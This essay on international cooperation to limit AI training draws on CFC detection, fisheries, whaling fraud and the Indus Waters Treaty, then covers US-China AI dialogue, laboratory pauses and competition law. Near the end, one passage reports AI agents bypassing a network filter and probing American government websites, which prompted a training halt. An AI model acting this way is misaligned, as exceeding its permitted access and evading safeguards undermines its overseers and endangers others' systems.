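The greatest disadvantage of an AI agreement is that training runs are harder to detect, because they leave no trace in the atmosphere. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world, so a station in Hawaii can detect production that a government on another continent has not reported. A training run leaves only a file of numbers, which its owner can hide, and a rise in electricity use that could equally come from serving customers. An AI agreement would have to rely more on informants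 and on people willing to ask questions on site to check official declarations independently. Such people also helped to expose the foam makers that used CFC-11.

Although CFC-11 emissions leave a trace in the air, scientists took about five years to publish evidence that they had risen and another year to locate the source of much of the increase. In Gan's main example, a government has at most 12 months to detect a breakout and respond.

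## Fisheries, whales and rivers as shared resources

Treaties on fish, whales and rivers limit what countries take out of a shared environment, whereas pollution treaties limit what they put in. Fish stocks and rivers are common-pool resources, and the theory of such resources began with the example of a shared pasture.

### From a village pasture to the open sea

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides how many cattle to keep. The owner of an extra cow keeps everything it earns, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra cow earns its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage to the pasture. The owner gains 1 and loses only 0.2, so he adds the cow. If all ten do the same, each gains 1 and loses 2. Hardin thought only private ownership or enforced rules could prevent this.

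The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had made and enforced such rules themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the common summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. The official who fined violators could keep half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

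Ostrom compared commons that lasted with others that failed, and drew up eight design principles for lasting ones. The last column of the table shows how well each principle works when the users are states.

| Principle | In a community | Among states |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Fish cross borders, and new countries start fishing |
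| Fitting rules | Rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more | States dispute what a fair share is |
| A say for users | Most users can help to change the rules | A single state can often block a change or opt out |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | States often report on themselves |
| Graduated penalties | A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeat offences bring larger ones | Many treaties have no penalty |
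| Dispute settlement | Users have a quick and cheap way to settle quarrels | Cases take years, and a state can ignore the ruling |
| Right to organise | The government lets users make their own rules | No government stands above states, either to interfere or to help |
| Layers | Small groups manage parts of a large system | Governments can control their own fleets or companies |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies that evaluated these principles and found the principles well supported. They also split three of them in two. For example, they separated monitoring the users from monitoring the resource, because a group can do one well and the other badly.

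That support comes from communities where neighbours see each other's cattle every day and depend on each other for much else. A government negotiating over fish speaks for thousands of people who may not comply with what it signs. Ostrom and four colleagues acknowledged further obstacles in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999). International rules need the consent of each state they bind, so a state can hold out for special treatment. With only one planet, states also can't learn from failures elsewhere, as villages can.

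### Whaling and false reports

Under a convention signed in 1946, governments set catch limits together in the International Whaling Commission, and each reported its own catch. The Soviet Union sent in false reports for decades. In the 1966–67 season, the fleet of the factory ship *Sovetskaya Ukraina* reported 2,727 whales, all of species it could legally hunt, but it had killed 5,127. Two other Soviet fleets left out another 5,323, which brought the season's unreported total to 7,723.

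*Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* compares the official figures with records from the whaling industry. From 1948 to 1979, Soviet whalers killed at least 190,183 whales there and reported 169,638. The deception was larger than the difference of about 20,500, because the Soviet Union exaggerated some catches to hide illegal ones. For blue whales, it reported 858 of at least 1,621 killed.

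False reports also misled the scientists who advised on the limits. According to *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* (1999), the Soviet fleet took more humpback whales in the Antarctic from 1949 to 1972 than all other fleets combined. In 1961 and 1962 it took several times as many as the commission's biologists thought the population could sustain.

Many people at the commission knew that the Soviet Union was whaling illegally, though probably not on what scale. Foreign observers on the ships might have stopped it much earlier, but the Soviet government, which had the most to hide, blocked an observer scheme until 1972.

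The scheme was also weak once it began. Soviet and Japanese whalers monitored each other, and the Soviet Union was supplying Japan with whale meat, so neither side had much reason to report the other. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes observers who had to watch operations around the clock, and crews who distracted them with a fake celebration and a bottle of vodka. Some observers joined the fraud by recording three undersized whales as two larger ones. *New data on Soviet catches of blue (Balaenoptera musculus) and right whales* reports that Soviet whalers killed 17 blue whales off Oregon and Washington in the summer of 1972, the year the scheme started. The scale of the fraud became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russian scientists released the true figures.

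A second weakness of the whaling convention is that members can opt out of a new rule by objecting in time. When the commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure but left the commission in 2019 to hunt in its own waters, so Norway might also have left if it had been unable to opt out. The halt still ended most commercial whaling, so a rule with a few open exceptions did more good than limits that some members had accepted but secretly broke.

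### Mackerel and the quarrel over shares

In the north-east Atlantic, the main problem is that governments can't agree on how to divide the catch. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, estimates the size of the mackerel stock each year and advises on a total catch. The coastal states usually endorse that total, but each then sets its own quota, and together the quotas exceed it. Over 15 years, catches exceeded the advice by an average of 39%, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*.

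New entrants made it harder to agree on shares of the catch. From about 2007, mackerel spread into Icelandic waters in large numbers, and Iceland's catch rose from almost nothing to over 100,000 tonnes a year. Iceland claimed a share because the fish were now feeding in its waters, while the countries that already fished mackerel based their claims on past catches. If negotiators count past catches towards future quotas, each country has a reason to fish heavily before a deal.

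| Year | ICES advice, in tonnes | Total that coastal states agreed | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576,958 | 576,958 | About twice the 2026 catch |
| 2026 | 174,357 | 299,010 (four states only) | About 400,000 expected |
| 2027 | 352,938 | 352,938 | – |

The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records that the states accepted the total catch scientists advised for 2025 but put off deciding how to share it. ICES then advised a 70% cut for 2026. ICES (2025) attributed the cut to a decline in the stock and a review that changed its estimate of the stock's size. The number of breeding fish had fallen below the critical limit, under which a stock struggles to replace itself.

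In December 2025, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes and on shares among themselves, according to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*. That total was 71% above the advice. World Fishing, a trade publication, reports that the four took 79.45% of it and left the European Union out. Even so, the deal held the coastal states' quotas to about 107.5% of the total, compared with almost 118% without it, according to Mairi Gougeon, a Scottish minister quoted by World Fishing.

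Russia, which is not one of the coastal states, had been setting itself an annual quota of 110,000 tonnes, according to a letter from the European Commission (2026). If it set the same quota in 2026, all the quotas together would exceed 140% of a total that was already too high. Talks on a full sharing deal in March 2026 made no progress (European Commission, *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel*, 2026).

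In June, the European Union, Britain and Iceland closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than the agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). In November, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission voted to reserve 1,765 tonnes for Russia in 2027, half a percent of the total, with sanctions if it took more. Russia voted against this, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. But the Faroe Islands gave Russia a mackerel quota of 4,959 tonnes for 2027 in exchange for cod and other fish, as Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027* reports. If this quota comes out of the Faroese share, the total catch won't rise, but the exchange shows how separate deals can weaken joint pressure.

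The stock has improved a little. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, puts the breeding stock just above the critical limit and attributes the improvement to the halving of the catch and a fair number of young fish reaching breeding age. Even if countries follow the advice for 2027, the stock has a 33% risk of falling below the limit in 2028. In October 2026 the coastal states accepted that advice but again failed to agree on how to divide the catch, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*.

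### How bluefin tuna recovered

Atlantic bluefin tuna had similar problems but recovered. In 2007 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean, about twice what its scientists had recommended. The scientists estimated that boats caught around 61,000 tonnes, much of it unreported.

Members then cut the limit to 12,900 tonnes by 2011, shortened the season and put observers on the largest boats. From 2008, each consignment of tuna needed a document recording who had caught it and where, and members were supposed to refuse imports without one. Japan bought most of the catch, so checks in that one market could make unreported fish hard to sell. In 2010, governments considered banning all international trade in bluefin. The proposal failed, but the fishing countries could see that they might face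 a ban if they did not improve.

The stock grew so much that the limit for 2023 reached 40,570 tonnes, more than three times its lowest level. Several good breeding years helped, so the rules were only part of the reason. Some cheating continued despite the documents, and in 2018 police in Europe broke up a large smuggling ring. But the case suggests that a limit is easier to enforce if buyers check too.

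Tracking AI chips from the factory would use the same principle, with the difference that suppliers would do the checking.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

In 1960, with the World Bank's help, India and Pakistan signed a treaty that divided the rivers of the Indus system between them. Dividing the rivers long avoided the annual quarrels over shares seen under the fisheries agreements. India got the three eastern rivers and Pakistan got the three western ones, which carry about 80% of the water. India may also use the western rivers for some irrigation and for hydroelectric plants that meet the treaty's design rules. The treaty survived the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the fighting of 1999.

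On 23 April 2025, a day after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". It blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) points out that the treaty allows the parties to modify or terminate it but does not mention abeyance.

India cannot yet hold back much water, because it lacks large storage dams on the western rivers. *Update Indus Waters Treaty for a changed era*, a New Indian Express editorial supporting the Indian position, says the government has stopped routine exchanges of river data, suspended joint meetings and sped up hydroelectric projects. India still passed on flood warnings during the monsoon.

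On 31 August 2026, a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty remains fully in force. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* reports that the court found that none of the grounds it considered, including terrorism, climate change and armed conflict, justified suspending the treaty. The court also barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels at the Ratle dam. *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reports that this order lasts until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on the dam's design, a ruling expected in July 2027.

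India, which has never recognised the court, replied that the ruling would not affect its projects (Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). Its position had not changed by late November 2026. A visiting Pakistani minister said he would discuss the treaty if India invited him (The New Indian Express, *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty*).

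Pakistan is downstream, so it can't retaliate by withholding water. Without the reciprocity that supports cooperation in a repeated game, it has to threaten something much worse. Arab News' *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’* (2026) quotes the chairman of Pakistan's Senate, who said that the country would treat any attempt to block or divert its water as an act of war.

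India had wanted changes to the Indus Waters Treaty for years, but it linked its suspension of the treaty to terrorism, an issue outside the agreement. It says it will restore the treaty only when Pakistan stops supporting terrorism.

### What carries over to AI training

Laboratories report many of their own test results and accidents, much as whaling countries reported their own catches. If laboratories leave out the worst incidents, outsiders will underestimate the danger, and any limits based on those reports will be too loose. Mutual inspection is not enough if both parties gain from silence, as the Soviet and Japanese whalers did. Two laboratories that inspected each other might both want to avoid stricter regulation, so their inspectors would need to answer to a third party. Two rival governments would have more reason to expose each other.

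The United States and China could also agree on how much total training compute is safe and still exceed it. If the total were 100, the United States might insist on 65 to keep its lead, while China might claim 50 as an equal. Basing the shares on existing data centres would reward whoever built fastest before the deal, just as fishing quotas based on past catches reward whoever caught the most. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by basing the shares on the data centres that existed at a chosen date in the past.

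A crisis over Taiwan or trade could interrupt an AI agreement, as the attack at Pahalgam interrupted the Indus treaty. The interruption might harm an AI agreement more, because a pause in AI training needs continuous monitoring, while Pakistan's rivers keep flowing without meetings or exchanges of data, at least until India builds more storage. If one government suspended inspections for a year, the suspension could use up the whole response window.

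The greatest difference from AI is that a fish stock can often recover from a mistake. Countries caught more than twice the advised amount of mackerel in 2026, and the stock stayed above the critical limit. Recovery isn't certain. Cod off Newfoundland remained scarce for decades after they collapsed around 1990. But a fisheries commission can usually lower a catch limit that proves too high. Governments can't recall a dangerous AI model once people have copied it, and if a catastrophe is large enough, they might not survive to correct the rules.

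A country also can't gain a permanent advantage by overfishing for one season, whereas a breakout in AI might bring a lasting one. Restraint in fishing also brings a visible reward, because the stock grows and the boats can catch more, as the bluefin fleets did. If restraint in AI prevents a disaster, nobody can be sure that the disaster would have happened otherwise. Governments may find such restraint harder to defend to voters and companies than a smaller catch now for a larger one later.

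## How cooperation on AI has begun

Mutual racing and mutual restraint can both be stable, so rivals that are already racing may carry on even if all of them would rather stop. A government or laboratory that stops alone usually ends up worse off, so before stopping it needs some reason to expect that the others will stop too.

### Talk and conditional promises

The easiest way to give a rival that reason is to announce a plan to hold back. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann explained why the rival might ignore the announcement. In the assurance game described earlier, where a lone breakout carries a 38% risk of catastrophe, a government that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 2.5 by holding back too and 2.3 by racing, so it would keep its promise if its rival believed it. But a government that planned to race would make the same promise, because it gets 2.3 if its rival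 believes the promise and only 1.0 if its rival doesn't.

Talk works better in experiments than this argument suggests. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had pairs choose between a safe option and one that paid more if both took it. Without messages, most pairs chose the safe option. Pairs almost always reached the better outcome when both players could announce their plans, but often failed to when only one could. A mistake cost these players very little, so the result may not apply to governments.

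A conditional promise ("we will pause if you do") spares a party from pausing alone, but each party must be able to see whether the other has met the condition. If two parties promise only to match each other, both can also keep racing without breaking their word. At least one of them therefore has to name an act and a date, for example by promising to halt training runs above a stated size from 1 March if the rival has accepted the same limit by then.

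### Small steps that invite a response

Tit for tat can't end a race either, because if both sides are racing and each copies the other's last move, neither stops. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. One state announces a series of conciliatory steps and takes the first on the promised date, without waiting for an agreement. Each step is easy for the other side to check and too small to weaken the state's ability to retaliate. The state invites its rival to reciprocate but continues for a while even if it doesn't. If the rival responds, the steps get larger. If the rival exploits them, the state retaliates just enough to undo the rival's gain and then resumes.

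Gan's payoffs can show what a country gains and loses by taking small steps. Suppose both countries are racing, the discount factor is 0.8, and a country that pauses completely for one round while its rival races has a 50% chance of losing the contest for good. If the rival ignores the pause, the country loses 0.4 immediately and an expected 0.8 later. If the rival joins the pause from the next round, the gain is worth 6. The country should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 18% likely to respond.

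Now suppose one side slows down by a tenth and loses 0.04 by doing so, but this is too little to let the rival win. If the rival responds and both slow by a further tenth each round, with benefits growing in proportion, the process is worth 2.7. Slowing down is then worthwhile even if the rival has only a 1.5% chance of responding. But success is worth less than half as much as before, because full restraint takes ten rounds to reach.

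The best-known trial of Osgood's method began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet press printed his speech, both sides made small concessions, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment". It is weak evidence for the method because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, they had already been discussing a test ban for years, and they kept building missiles after signing the treaty.

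### The hotline and the naval agreement

Confidence-building measures are exchanges of information and rules for contact that make each side less afraid of surprise. They usually don't limit weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It opened that August as a teleprinter line, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to work. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israel attacked an American ship during its war with its Arab neighbours, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate.

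The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships that harassed each other and sometimes collided. It set rules for keeping ships clear of each other, banned simulated attacks, and required yearly meetings at which naval officers reviewed recent incidents. It did not limit the size of either navy or where it could sail. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. By then the meetings had continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

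Such measures can also grow stricter. In 1975 European states, the United States and Canada agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days and added inspections that the host state could not refuse.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Little else followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments.

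US and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September to prepare the next summit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The Chinese state news agency's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), included only one sentence about AI.

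The White House fact sheet issued after the summit in Washington set out a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Beijing's statement still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

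Bessent described the plans more fully on 10 November, in a speech released by the Treasury. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, which suggests that the channel was not yet working seven weeks after the summit.

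Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when negotiators would work them out. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither statement.

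| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Proposal to notify each other of national security incidents | The teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues" |
| Washington summit, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails", and a human involved in major military operations | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

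None of these accounts of Shenzhen mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place or whether the leaders' conversation counted as one. The two governments agree on the principle of human control, but a promise that a human will be involved is hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it.

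### What the incident channel leaves open

The September announcement did not specify which incidents would count. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at the Australian health portal would not have met that standard, but it would have qualified under Paul Triolo's suggestion of unauthorised access to websites. A low threshold produces more alerts, but it also gives the two sides practice in handling minor cases before a serious one.

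It also matters whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could describe an attack it had ordered as an accident, or disbelieve an honest warning from another government. Technical evidence would help, but a detailed report could reveal how an unreleased model works or where a network is weak. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

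The choice of agency seems unsettled too. In earlier AI talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while several ministries supported the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks did the preparatory work. Economic officials have the leaders' attention, but they are unlikely to be the people who trace a runaway AI agent. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes.

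Even a well-run channel would not detect a breakout, because it carries only what a government knows and chooses to report. It would support restraint mainly as a small first step. If both sides promptly reported embarrassing accidents, each would learn something about the other's honesty before much depended on it.

### Channels that close in a crisis

In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks with American military commanders and defence officials, along with meetings on safety at sea. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Most of the military contacts resumed only after Xi and Biden met that November.

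American officials tend to see such channels as most valuable when relations are bad. Beijing has treated them as a part of good relations that it can withdraw in protest. If it treated the AI channel the same way, it might close the channel during a dispute over Taiwan, when each government would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. To make this less likely, the two governments could have technical staff run the channel, keep it out of trade and military talks, and promise in writing to keep it open during disputes. Frequent test messages, like those on the Moscow hotline, would at least show whether the other side was still responding.

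The AI talks have so far been tied to trade. They grew out of the trade negotiations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November and that two Chinese ministries objected. It is encouraging that the summit still went ahead three days later, but analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip rules and American politics to strain relations further.

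### Pauses and offers between laboratories

The laboratories have gone further than the governments, though mostly by acting separately. A July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" showed support for slower development but was not binding. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each laboratory, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

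This exchange resembles Osgood's method because Anthropic announced a limited step that others could observe, and its closest rival responded. The step also addresses the problem that Fudenberg and Koh identified, that a laboratory can hide its progress until release. But evaluators don't slow training by themselves, and they help rivals trust each other only if they are allowed to report what they see. Only the second step, coordination on pace, would require restraint.

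OpenAI and Anthropic have also interrupted their own training. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI also halted other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the halt to an agent that had bypassed a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident of additional safeguards.

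These pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop some of its training at short notice. They are weaker evidence about cooperation, because each company was responding to its own failures and could restart without asking anyone. A laboratory that pauses to repair its controls may resume competing as soon as those controls work.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

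| Measure | Does it limit training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | No | Only in part, since incidents can stay hidden | Yes, both governments must take part |
| "Joint guardrails" | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | No | Yes, if they may publish | Anthropic's promise does not; OpenAI made its promise in response |
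| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, for a time | Mostly on the company's word | No |
| White House accord | No | In part, through auditors | Six companies signed together, but nothing compels them |

So far, no measure combines a limit on training with a way to check it and a matching duty for rivals. An easy next step would be to let the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI confirm publicly when a pause begins and ends. If the law allowed it, each company could then make its next pause conditional on a similar pause by the other.

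### The obstacle of competition law

American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts normally condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether it did any good. Safety is a poor defence for such agreements. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A court might treat a pause in risky research more leniently than a limit on sales, but laboratories could hardly rely on that.

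European law is more permissive of agreements that benefit the public. Around 2000, the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. But in 2021 it fined German carmakers €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Laboratories that agreed to limit their progress in safety as well as capability would be in a similar position to the carmakers.

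Competition law interferes most with the most helpful kind of promise, a private agreement between laboratories to slow down if others do. A laboratory may pause on its own or admit evaluators, and rivals may jointly ask a government for stricter rules, but such an agreement carries much more legal risk. Legislators could remove that risk by requiring the slowdown themselves or by exempting safety agreements that a regulator supervises. Supervision would also guard against companies using a safety agreement to keep prices high or newcomers out.

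### Those who reject slowing down

The American government has not asked the laboratories to slow down. After the September summit, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race. He seems to assume that a single breakout could win the race permanently, and repeated dealings do least to encourage restraint in that case.

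Bessent told a congressional committee that companies should decide for themselves whether to slow down but should be liable for what they build, according to The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026). Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harm that it could afford to pay for, but it is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth.

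Others in Washington object to the form cooperation might take. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke against global rules at the Shenzhen summit. This objection rules out a treaty run by an international body, but not necessarily a bargain between two governments. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September, but two months later he announced joint guardrails with China.

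China calls for coordination on AI safety but rejects slower development. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed the American executives' calls to pace development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times. A country that is behind has reason to be suspicious, because a pause that froze the present gap would favour the leader. The United States was also tightening its chip controls at the time.

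ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back without an agreement when it judges its own product unsafe, but not that companies would do so when they might lose the lead by delaying and most of the harm would fall on others.
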